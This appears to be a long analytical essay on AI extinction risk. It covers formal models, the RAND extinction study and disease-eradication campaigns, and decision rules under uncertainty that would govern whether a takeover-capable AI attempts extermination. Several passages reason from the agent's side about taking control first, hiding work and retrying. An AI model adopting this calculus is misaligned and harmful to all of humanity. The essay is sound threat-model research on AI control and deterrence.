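One response would be to build a better model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They explain their method with the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot be used to check the argument that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved.

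Kovarik and colleagues go through a typical argument for extinction and ask what a model would need at each step. The argument begins with the claim that we cannot state our values precisely, because ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. A useful model therefore cannot treat these ideas as basic. They give the example of an uninformative model in which the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm".

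The next steps in the argument are that an agent with the wrong goal would disrupt its surroundings for resources, and that extreme disruption would kill us because we depend on our bodies and our environment. So in the model, the agent must be able to take apart almost anything, and extinction must be possible. The following step is that a powerful agent could get around any restrictions. To test this, the model must include at least one of several complications, such as other agents that respond flexibly or physical restrictions that the agent can break.

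The model should also be a serious attempt to represent the real world, yet simple enough for experts to find the agent's best strategy and prove that it is the best. Simple games are easy to solve but leave out what the argument is about, while a realistic simulation would be far too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that building a model that meets all their conditions may be exceedingly difficult, though they do not prove it impossible. They also suggest that the danger, if there is one, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

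If they are right, the limits of the formal models are not evidence against the danger. Gallow's model treats worlds as basic items, and Turner's treats states the same way, so neither can be used to work out whether heavy industry would kill everyone or whether a physical barrier would hold. A table with one row each for extermination, containment and coexistence has the same limit, because it can show how a decision depends on its inputs, but somebody has to supply those inputs.

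An experiment would be even harder to set up than a model. Kovarik and colleagues point out that we should not build a powerful AI to test whether it would cause extinction unless we are already confident that it would not.

### If the goals are not random

Gallow and Tarsney both acknowledge that developers do not draw an AI's goals at random. Gallow grants random desires for the sake of argument, but considers it a fair objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real goals would be close to random.

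Thorstad uses this point against the fear of AI. He accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he thinks broader training makes such mistakes rarer and less extreme. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

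The answer is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence that a much more capable system would be moved by the reasons in that answer. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that it would be. Thorstad also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but he replies that people who expect the motivation to be missing have to give an argument for that.

People who fear AI can also argue from the fact that goals are not random. In Gallow's model, we can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another, so it might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Real goals are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips will usually want more of them, and extra metal and energy would help it make them. If training tends to produce goals of this kind, resources would be useful to far more agents than the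 random model implies, and Gallow's result would underestimate how often agents seek them.

The two sides therefore disagree about what goals training produces, and a calculation that assumes random goals cannot settle that question. Gallow himself ends by calling for more careful empirical work on what goals AI systems are likely to have.

Others reply that even a weak bias matters when so much is at stake. Suppose something like Gallow's biases raised the chance of extermination only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. With eight billion people alive, the increase alone would amount to an expected 800,000 deaths. Tarsney says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so we hardly need a precise figure to decide whether to worry. He would rather know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited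 and failure would be very bad for it. An agent that doubts it could kill everyone is in that position, and nobody has calculated how likely it would be to seek power.

This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't help us arrive at the original figure of 1 in 1,000. The chance that Sia would exterminate people came to 91% or 10% depending on how we counted its plans, and adding a small percentage to an arbitrary number gives another arbitrary number.

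Gallow and Thorstad criticize arguments that an AI would seize power, but this does not show that it wouldn't. If we have no idea what an agent wants, we can't predict that it will kill us or rely on it to leave us alone. Thorstad thinks that governments should have a strong argument for the danger before they give it so much attention. Someone deciding whether to let a company switch on such an agent could reasonably ask the company for an equally strong argument that the agent is safe.

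## How hard it is to eliminate a species

An agent's goals determine what it would gain from our extinction, but they have little effect on how hard we would be to kill. So even without knowing what the agent wants, we can look for evidence on how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much the agent would lose by trying. The examples so far used invented figures for both, such as a 50% chance of killing everyone. Better figures might come from a RAND study of whether an AI could cause human extinction, or from more than seventy years of deliberate human attempts to wipe out other species.

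### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer led the study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with Lathrop and Moon, and explains its design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to refute it by describing one in which every human dies. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing us, not whether it would try, so their work is about p in the formula.

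RAND researchers examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for it to do so through nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens or determine whether it was likely, according to passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They called only deliberate changes to the climate a true extinction threat, but were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely challenging, but not impossible.

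A species is hard to eliminate partly because it can recover from very few survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people would be enough, and something that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. To leave fewer than 4,000 out of eight billion, it would have to kill more than 99.99995%. These figures probably overstate the difficulty a little. The team also points out that a small remnant would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that a capable enemy might combine several threats.

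They conclude that an extermination project would fail unless the AI had extinction as its objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and could keep operating without people. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The condition about objectives doesn't affect p, because the formula already assumes that the agent tries. Persuasion would be an obstacle mainly for weaker systems, since a superintelligent agent should be very good at it. Operating without people looks harder. The agent would still have to reach isolated communities after most people had died, and the team expects that by then the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Unless the agent had already replaced that infrastructure, it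 would have fewer working machines for this last stage, which is the hardest part of the project.

The team also concludes that extinction is implausible in all their scenarios unless somebody seeks it. This seems to contradict Soares, who expects an indifferent agent to kill us as a by-product. But in the climate scenario, they reason that changes on the necessary scale would have to be hidden from human observers, which nobody does by accident. An agent that had already taken control would not need to hide the work. The finding is therefore evidence against accidental extinction while people can still intervene, but has little bearing on what happens afterwards.

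### An agent with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that nothing confines a future AI to three technologies, and that people can hardly predict what a far more intelligent system would think of. Its main argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter defending the post added that the AI would have billions of years.

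The odds depend heavily on how much time the agent has. Suppose people hold out in 100 separate refuges, and the agent has a 90% chance of eliminating any one of them in a single attempt. Its chance of eliminating all 100 on the first attempt is only about one in 38,000. If it can try again wherever it failed, that chance rises to 37% after two rounds and 90% after three. This assumes that the survivors cannot strike back or learn from earlier rounds, which is realistic only if the agent is firmly in control.

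The Observatory is therefore right that the RAND study provides little evidence about p for an agent that has already won. Commenters replied that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone, and one wanted the Observatory to describe a concrete strategy that the study had missed. The post doesn't offer one. But an agent with no deadline wouldn't need a very clever strategy, because an unreliable one would be enough if the agent could repeat it.

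An AI that had taken control would still need a motive to exterminate humans. After the Dutch surrender in 1940, what happened to people depended on what the German occupiers wanted. They left most of the population alive but murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. An AI in control would have the same freedom to kill or spare people, and as Christiano argues, it would gain almost nothing by killing them.

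The Observatory's argument also suggests that even an agent that wanted everyone dead should take control first, rather than attempt extermination in a single stroke. In the earlier example, the agent had a 50% chance of killing everyone directly and a 70% chance of achieving containment. If it could kill everyone at leisure once they were powerless, containing them first would raise its chance of extermination to almost 70%.

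### Six campaigns against diseases

Nobody has attempted to exterminate humanity, so the agent would have to use attempts on other species as its reference class. The best known are campaigns to eradicate diseases, in which people try to destroy every wild population of a virus, a bacterium or a parasite.

| Target | Main campaign | Known spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1967–1980 | About $300 million | Success; last natural case in 1977 |
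| Rinderpest, a cattle disease | 1994–2011 | — | Success |
| Malaria | 1955–1969 | — | The World Health Organization (WHO) gave up the global goal |
| Yaws, a bacterial infection | 1952–1964, later revived | — | About 95% fewer cases, then a resurgence; new target of 2030 |
| Polio | Since 1988 | Over $3 billion from Rotary alone | 48 wild cases in 2026 by late October |
| Guinea worm | Since the mid-1980s | $500 million from the Carter Center | 10 human cases in 2025 |

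Polio has been close to eradication for years. Wild cases have fallen by 99.9% since 1988, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Two of the three wild types are gone, but the remaining one caused 52 cases in 2025 and 48 in 2026 by late October, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan*. The table shows only one donor's share of the spending, as reported in UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026).

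Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch by drinking infested water. It affected an estimated 3.5 million people when the Carter Center, a charity Jimmy Carter founded, began to lead the campaign to eradicate it, according to CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*. The 10 cases in 2025 were the fewest on record, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). Yaws has also declined again. Mediafax's *Boala viermelui de Guineea, aproape eradicată* reports that 136 countries were free of its transmission in 2025.

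Two of the six campaigns have succeeded, though laboratories still hold samples of both viruses. An agent might therefore take one in three as its starting estimate of p. But if polio and Guinea worm disappear in the next few years, the success rate will rise to two in three, so six campaigns are too few for a precise estimate. The sample is also favourable, because health officials chose diseases that they thought they could eradicate, and nobody has launched a serious campaign to eradicate the common cold.

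Elimination succeeds much more often on a smaller scale. WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026) reports that 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease by June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2020. Conservationists have also cleared rats, goats, cats and other invasive animals from hundreds of islands, and most of their attempts have worked. The shoreline limits the area they have to clear and lets them prevent the animals from returning. But clearing rats from an island leaves them alive everywhere else. An agent that used these local successes to estimate its chance of exterminating a species found on every continent would be far too optimistic.

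### Why the last survivors cost the most

Suppose a campaign starts with a million targets, and each year of searching finds half of those that are left. It finds 500,000 in the first year, but takes about 20 years to get down to the last one. If every year costs the same, finding the last target costs as much as finding the first half million.

Real campaigns face a steeper rise than this, because the remaining targets are the ones that the methods used so far cannot reach. In Pakistan's last vaccination drive of 2025, health workers reached more than 98% of a target of 45 million children (The Independent, *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025 despite attacks on vaccination*). The rest could be as many as 900,000 children, and the campaign has particular trouble reaching those in parts of one north-western province. Most people who catch polio show no symptoms, so the virus can also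 spread for some time before anyone notices.

The Guinea worm campaign shows how much work it takes to find very few cases. In 2025, health workers investigated more than a million rumours of infection, over 100,000 for every confirmed human case. Some presumably concerned animals, since the worm also lives in dogs and other species. El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) lists 683 animal infections in six countries, 445 of them in Cameroon. Animal infections rose slightly in 2025, even as human cases fell by a third. Human cases alone therefore make the worm seem much closer to extinction than it is.

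The people running the campaign must also confirm that the disease is gone. WHO will not declare it eradicated until every country has gone at least three years in a row without a human or animal infection. An agent hunting people would have the same difficulty. It could not tell whether the remaining survivors were well hidden or there were none left, so it would have to keep searching for some time after killing the last one.

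A campaign that stops early can lose most of what it gained. Afghanistan had two cases of wild polio in 2022 and six in 2023. The Taliban banned house-to-house polio vaccination in September 2024, and the country had 21 cases in 2025 and 42 in the first ten months of 2026. A former UNICEF official told VOA that malnutrition and a lack of public awareness also play a part, so the ban may not explain the whole rise. The risk of such a resurgence helps explain why health agencies keep spending so much on so few cases.

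A superintelligent agent would have less reason to kill every human than people have to eradicate a virus. A virus needs only a few new hosts to start spreading again, whereas a few thousand people would need centuries to rebuild a population and an economy that could threaten the agent. As Brennan-Marquez's argument implies, the agent might well leave some people alive, unless it wanted extinction for its own sake or expected to stop monitoring the survivors.

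### A barrier that failed

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. The United States eradicated it in 1966 by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies, which mate with wild ones but produce no young. The campaign later drove the fly back through Mexico and Central America, and a permanent barrier in Panama kept it from returning. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that the fly surged in Panama in 2023, spread north and reached Texas in June 2026. By 29 November, the US had confirmed 191 infestations, 104 of them that month. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased movement of animals, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance.

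Driving the fly back again will be expensive. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. will build sterile fly factory in Texas to stop screwworm* (2025) reports that the US government planned a $750 million plant that would produce about 300 million sterile flies a week. USDA (2025), the US agriculture department, puts the output of the plant in Panama at a third of that. But the new plant would cost about a fifteenth of the $11.1 billion that Texas could lose in cattle, hunting and wildlife if the fly became established.

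The screwworm barrier contained the fly rather than exterminating it, and it broke down after several decades. This illustrates Soares's objection to leaving antagonists alive, which is that a guard has to succeed every year. However, the guards here were governments with other priorities, and the fly can spread wherever it finds a wounded animal. An agent with tireless machines would be less likely to let its barrier decay. Its captives would also find it much harder to recover than the fly did, since they would need factories as well as a large population.

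The comparison also suggests that extermination would cost little. If a government can push a pest out of half a continent for a tiny share of its budget, the expense would be negligible for an agent that controlled all of Earth's industry. The things that might deter it are losing the people who run that industry and whatever those people could do to it in return.

### How people weigh an extinction

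The screwworm's return has strengthened the case for eradicating it completely. Ecologists, ethicists and other researchers discussed this at a workshop in 2024. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which presents their conclusions, argues that deliberate extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". It compares three cases in which genetic changes could help to wipe out a species.

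The screwworm is a leading candidate for deliberate extinction. It causes a great deal of suffering, and its recent resurgence suggests that only complete eradication would be permanent. The fly survives across most of South America, where the usual method would probably be too expensive, but genetic changes could make it cheaper and more effective. The considerations against extinction are any value the species has in itself and any benefit to its surroundings, such as keeping deer numbers down. Its ecological role is not well studied, but North and Central America lived without the fly for years with no known serious environmental harm, and most of the 19 authors favour its extinction.

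The mosquitoes that carry malaria do far more damage than the screwworm, since the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Kaebnick and colleagues think the argument for wiping out these mosquitoes is arguably stronger, and they expect that other species would fill the ecological role of any that disappeared. But they do not choose extinction here, because vaccines, bed nets and other measures can eliminate the malaria parasite without eliminating the mosquitoes. Killing a species should be credited only with the benefits that nothing else would provide. In the formula, Vs is very high, but Valt is nearly as high.

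The third case is rats and mice, which threaten many birds on islands where they are not native. An inherited genetic change could remove them from those islands more humanely than poison. But if an altered animal escaped, the change might conceivably spread through the whole species. Kaebnick and colleagues would reject even a local programme that carried more than a negligible risk of such spread, although most people regard rats and mice as pests.

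The group's later Hastings Center essay, *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, adds that economic interest alone would not justify a deliberate extinction. An indifferent agent would have no such rule. It would share our reasons for caring about alternatives and side effects, but not our reluctance to destroy a species as such, so we cannot infer from our own restraint that it would be restrained too.

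People could also remove the screwworm from one continent and watch the effects for decades before considering whether to remove it elsewhere. An agent that began by killing the people of one region would learn something about the side effects, but it would also reveal its intentions to everyone else.

### Extinctions that nobody intended

People have deliberately rid the wild of two viruses and two types of a third. Over the past few centuries, they have also unintentionally wiped out hundreds of species of animals and plants. Hunters killed passenger pigeons, which once numbered in the billions, for meat and sport until none were left. Sailors accidentally carried rats to islands, where the rats ate the eggs of birds that had never met a predator. When conservationists took the last California condors into captivity, they treated the birds for parasites, and a louse that lived only on condors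 apparently died out.

Habitat destruction can eliminate a species without anyone having to find the last survivors. A farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs that are hiding as well as those in plain view. Eradication campaigns slow down because each remaining animal costs more to find and kill, but this doesn't slow the farmer, since killing frogs isn't his aim.

Species therefore disappear far more often as a by-product of other activity than through deliberate extermination. This supports Greenblatt's estimate that industrial expansion accounts for most of the risk of extinction after a takeover. But humans would not necessarily be easy victims. Most of the species we have destroyed by accident lived in small areas or depended on a few other species. Rats, mice and cockroaches have survived both our building and our attempts to kill them, and people are at least as widespread and adaptable.

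The passenger pigeon shows that a large population does not guarantee survival, but it lived on a single continent and nested in enormous colonies. Humans are spread across the planet, so an agent would have to change almost all of it to kill everyone by accident. Vermeer doubts that ordinary climate change could kill everyone, since people would move as far as the poles if they had to. Soares has much larger changes in mind, which would kill people wherever they lived.

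### From viruses to people

An agent that started from the disease campaigns' success rate of one in three would still have to adjust for the differences between those diseases and humanity. The most obvious difference is that humans can learn of a campaign against them and organise to resist it, which lowers the estimate. Polio vaccinators have met such resistance on a small scale, from militants who falsely claim that the vaccine is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children. Since the 1990s, attackers have killed more than 200 polio workers and police officers in Pakistan. If a small minority can delay a campaign meant to help people, billions who knew that an agent was trying to kill them could do far more, at least while they still had power.

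The agent's intelligence raises the estimate, but by less than one might expect. Health workers have known for decades how to stop Guinea worm, largely by getting people to filter their drinking water through cloth and keep infected people and animals out of water sources. The campaign has still taken about forty years, because somebody had to reach every village and persuade its residents. A cleverer planner would have made fewer mistakes and spotted outbreaks sooner, but it would have needed just as many people to do the work in the villages. A superintelligent agent's success would depend on how many machines it could send and whether people could stop them.

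Some campaigns failed because people ran out of money or patience. Countries let their yaws programmes lapse once the disease became rare, and donors lost faith in the malaria campaign when mosquitoes grew resistant to insecticide. An agent that did not get bored or depend on donors would be more likely to succeed, which also raises the estimate. However, losing interest can be sensible when costs rise and gains shrink. An agent that compared expected values at every stage might leave the last few thousand people alive for the same reason, so persistence would raise p only for an agent that had something to gain from finishing.

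Two differences from past eradication campaigns raise the estimate. First, people are easier targets than most pests because we are large, need a lot of food, and reproduce slowly, whereas a screwworm population can recover within months. Second, health agencies had to protect the people and animals that carried the disease. An indifferent agent would have no such restriction, except where damage to the surroundings would hurt its own plans.

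The remaining difference is the consequence of failure. WHO faced no retaliation when it gave up on eradicating malaria, and health agencies were free to try again. The disease campaigns are therefore evidence about how often such projects succeed when the target cannot retaliate and the eradicator can keep trying. An agent already in control would be in a similar position, and could expect to do better than one in three. An agent that people could still destroy might get only one attempt. In the first example, the agent needed a 60% chance of success, so it would have to believe that its intelligence and persistence could nearly double the historical success rate against the first target able to fight back.

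## How an agent should choose when it does not know the odds

The disease campaigns suggest that about one extermination attempt in three succeeds, but the differences between viruses and people push that figure up and down by unknown amounts. An agent reasoning from this record might conclude only that its chance of killing everyone, p, is between 20% and 90%. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and coexistence is worth 60 for certain. The agent should then attempt extermination if p is above 60% and leave people alone if it is below, but its estimate doesn't determine which is the case. Whether it should hold back depends on the rule it uses to choose when the odds are unknown, and under some rules ignorance makes the attempt more attractive.

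### Settling on one number

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational agent always has a definite probability of success, even when it has little evidence. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) describes such an agent as settling on its probabilities "by whatever means" and then comparing expected values in the usual way. If the agent takes the midpoint of its range, 55%, it expects 55 points from extermination and should refrain.

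The width of the range does not affect the choice of a *risk-neutral* agent, which cares only about expected value. Such an agent would also refrain if its estimates ran only from 54% to 56%, but it should attempt extermination if they ran from 35% to 95%, because the midpoint would then be 65%.

The midpoint also depends on whether the agent averages probabilities or odds. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 1, and a 90% chance to odds of 9 to 1. Halfway between 0.25 and 9 is 4.625, which is a chance of about 82%, so an agent that averaged the odds should go ahead.

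Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of multiple partitions, and it also arose in counting the plans of Gallow's imaginary agent Sia. It affects the *principle of indifference*, the rule that an agent should give possibilities equal probabilities when it has no evidence favouring any of them. Greaves notes that the problem is especially common with continuous quantities. She still thinks some restricted version of the principle must be true, since nobody could interpret a medical trial without something like it. But if a Bayesian agent is this close to its break-even point, its decision may depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

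### Keeping the whole range

The agent could instead decline to settle on a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models that represent an agent's beliefs as a set of probabilities, and compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion.

One motivation for these models is a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Some experiments have found this pattern to be less common than researchers once thought. People who choose this way seem to dislike unknown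 odds, but they may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. An agent that wondered whether its opportunity was a trap would have the same suspicion.

If the agent keeps its range, it needs a rule for choosing. Under *maxmin expected utility*, it judges each option by its lowest expected value in that range, which is 20 for extermination and 60 for coexistence, so it should refrain. Under *minimax regret*, it picks the option with the smaller worst-case regret, meaning the most expected value it could lose by not knowing p. If it attempts extermination when p is 20%, it expects 20 points instead of 60, a regret of 40. If it refrains when p is 90%, it gets 60 points instead of an expected 90, a regret of only 30, so it should again refrain.

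Minimax regret is not a very cautious rule, though. When the agent has only these two options and knows what coexistence is worth, it always makes the same choice under this rule as it would using the midpoint of the range. If we raise the bottom of the range from 20% to 35%, the possible regret from attempting extermination falls to 25, so the agent should attempt it. A maxmin agent still should not, because it attempts extermination only if its most pessimistic estimate is above 60%.

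Greaves considers three other ways to choose with a set of probabilities. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every probability in the set. Extermination is better if p is 90% and coexistence is better if p is 20%, so both are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any probability in the set, so neither extermination nor coexistence is permissible. On the third rule, there is a definite answer only if every probability in the set gives the same one, so it is indeterminate whether extermination is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel about such choices. But an agent that followed it would still have to choose, and the rule does not favour restraint.

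The liberal rule also makes an agent hard to influence with incentives. Suppose people raise the value of coexistence from 60 to 70. A Bayesian agent at the midpoint would now be further from attempting extermination. The liberal rule would still permit both acts, because the agent's range still includes probabilities above and below 70%. People would have to raise the value of coexistence above 90 to rule out the attempt.

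The philosopher Adam Elga argued that keeping a range of probabilities is irrational. Suppose an agent knows nothing about how a coin is biased. It is offered a bet that loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, then a second that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The liberal rule lets it decline both, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A superintelligence might notice this and settle on a single probability, but it could also keep the range and plan to take both bets. According to the encyclopedia, Elga has acknowledged an imprecise rule that forbids declining both. We therefore can't assume that a superintelligence would reason like an orthodox Bayesian.

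### When peace is uncertain too

So far the agent has known exactly what coexistence is worth. It probably wouldn't. People might trade with it for centuries, or they might retrain it next month. Suppose coexistence could be worth anything from 10 to 80:

| Rule | Coexistence worth 60 | Coexistence worth 10 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoints | 55 against 60: refrain | 55 against 45: attempt |
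| Maxmin | 20 against 60: refrain | 20 against 10: attempt |
| Minimax regret | 40 against 30: refrain | 60 against 80: attempt |
| Liberal rule | Both permissible | Both permissible |

In the first two rows, the agent picks the higher number, and in the third it picks the lower one. Three of the four verdicts change. An agent that guards against the worst case now attempts extermination, because the worst case for peace is worse than the worst case for an attempt.

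Part of the change comes from the drop in the average value of coexistence from 60 to 45. Suppose instead that coexistence is worth between 15 and 100, with a midpoint of 57.5. An agent that maximises expected value at the midpoints now chooses coexistence, by 57.5 to 55, while a more cautious agent that follows maxmin still chooses extermination, by 20 to 15.

The maxmin agent would leave people alone if they could guarantee that coexistence would never be worth less than 25. Improving only the best case would not change its choice, however large the improvement. The agent that averages would value an extra ten points equally at either end of the range.

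A similar problem arises for risk-averse agents. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious with resources. But a very cautious AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of an even worse fate, such as endless suffering. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare. It also thinks paying AIs would help in many cases, since a cautious agent that can spend its wages on making a catastrophe less severe gains almost as much as it would by preventing one.

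### Discounting the chance of success

An agent can be cautious even when it knows the odds. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of such caution begins by rewriting the formula for expected value. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that an option's expected value equals the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. If extermination has a 75% chance of success, and failure is worth 0 and success 100, its expected value is 0 + 0.75 × 100, or 75.

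Buchak lets the agent change the weight it puts on each improvement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, the risk-weighted value of an act is

REU = Σ r(Pᵢ)·(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

where the outcomes run from worst to best, u(xᵢ) is the value of an outcome, Pᵢ is the chance of doing at least that well, and r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose r squares the probability. The weight on success then falls from 0.75 to 0.5625, and extermination is worth 56.25. The agent should refrain, though an agent that maximised expected value would go ahead. Its break-even probability has risen from 60% to about 77%.

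The same theory also describes agents that enjoy risk. If r takes the square root of the probability, any chance of success above 36% is enough. So even if we know that an agent follows Buchak's theory, we can infer little about what it will choose until we know its r.

A common defence of plain expected value relies on repetition. If the agent faced this choice 100 times, it would earn about 7,500 points by always gambling and exactly 6,000 by always refusing. The chance that gambling would earn less than refusing is below one in a thousand. But an agent is unlikely to face a decision about extermination 100 times, so this defence seems weak here.

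However, a cautious agent may have to follow expected value for another reason. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) considers an agent that cares about the total value in the world, most of which is outside its control. Suppose events elsewhere will add between 0 and 10,000 points to that total, all amounts equally likely. If the agent chooses a peace worth 60 points, the total has a 50.6% chance of exceeding 5,000. If it takes the 75% gamble on extermination, the chance is 50.75%. The gamble gives a better chance than peace of exceeding any total above 80 points.

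An option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind, the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant. Even a very cautious agent should take a dominant option. For an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the universe, the stake in any one decision would be small compared with its uncertainty about everything else. Caution would therefore restrain it less than it would an agent that cared about its own small holdings.

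### Why twice the resources may not be twice as good

The scale from 0 to 100 measures how far an outcome meets the agent's goals, and this value need not rise in proportion to the agent's resources. Suppose coexistence would leave the agent with 1% of the resources it could ever control, while successful extermination would give it all of them and failure would leave it with none. If twice the resources are always twice as good, the agent should attempt extermination whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If value rises with the square root of resources, 1% of the resources gives the agent 10% of the value, so its chance of success must be above 10%. If the agent's project achieves little without a large share of the resources, value might instead rise with the square of resources. Then 1% of the resources gives only 0.01% of the value, and any chance of success above 0.01% is enough.

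Forethought wants a curve that flattens much sooner. Its leading example is an AI with wealth of *w* dollars and a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility is 0.98 at $394 and just under 1 if it owns the whole universe, so it would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling everything. People could pay it that sum at about ten cents a day. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would demand more than half the universe to give up that 50% chance.

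These examples concern rebellion, which need not kill anyone, but the same arithmetic applies to extermination. If the offer is large enough, the AI should cooperate when it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Forethought accepts that payment won't work on an AI that is almost certain of victory. If such an AI puts its chance of success at 99.9% and its chance of being paid at 95%, no payment will persuade it to cooperate.

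Forethought thinks this particular preference is stable, so a superintelligence would not reason its way out of it, however foolish it seems. Nobody can exploit an agent that has it by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Repeating the gamble would not make the agent accept it either, because an agent with this curve that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes the whole series. Many other cautious agents would start to gamble if they saw themselves as facing the choice many times, or as one of many copies facing it at once.

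It is less clear that anyone could train a superintelligence to be risk-averse. Companies can test AI systems only on small gambles, and Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and checking whether the caution persists at $100,000. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes choices. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But the model was answering questions about enormous prizes, without a real chance to seize one. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* would be surprised if current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to a superintelligence, and added that anyone who could instil such a precise preference could presumably also stop the AI from wanting to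 cover the universe in paperclips.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

An agent that maximises expected value and sees no limit to how good things can get can favour extermination even when success is extremely unlikely. Suppose it thinks a world without people might be worth 10²⁰ points instead of 100. A one in a billion billion chance of success is then worth 100 points, more than the 60 it expects from peace. Philosophers call such cases "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. Tarsney considers it implausible that an agent must always accept such gambles.

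The same argument also gives the agent reasons not to kill. There might be one chance in a billion billion that some distant civilisation would reward it just as much for sparing humanity, or that a human would one day discover how to multiply its resources. Its decision would then depend on which of these tiny probabilities was larger, and it is least able to estimate probabilities this small. Infinite rewards make the problem worse. Tarsney points out that if an option has any chance of an infinitely good outcome and any chance of an infinitely bad one, the agent cannot use expected value to compare it with any other option.

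A limit on value prevents all this. If no outcome is worth more than 100 points, a one-in-a-billion-billion chance adds at most 10⁻¹⁶ points to a gamble's expected value. Tarsney's stochastic dominance is another solution, because background uncertainty is less likely to make a gamble dominant when its appeal depends on a very small chance of a very large gain. An agent that followed it would often be free to either accept or decline such a gamble.

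### Waiting for better information

Both kinds of single-number agent, cautious or not, have a strong reason to find out more before doing something they cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if we may later learn how valuable a wild area is, preserving it now has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. A developer who waits a year can still dam an untouched valley, whereas flooding it now rules out restoring it later. The OECD calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

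Suppose the agent's chance of success is either 90% or 20%, that it considers the two equally likely, and that it can find out which is true before it decides. It will attempt extermination if the chance is 90%, for an expected 90 points, and leave people alone if the chance is 20%, for 60 points. Waiting to find out is therefore worth 75 points on average, compared with 55 for acting now and 60 for ruling out extermination for good.

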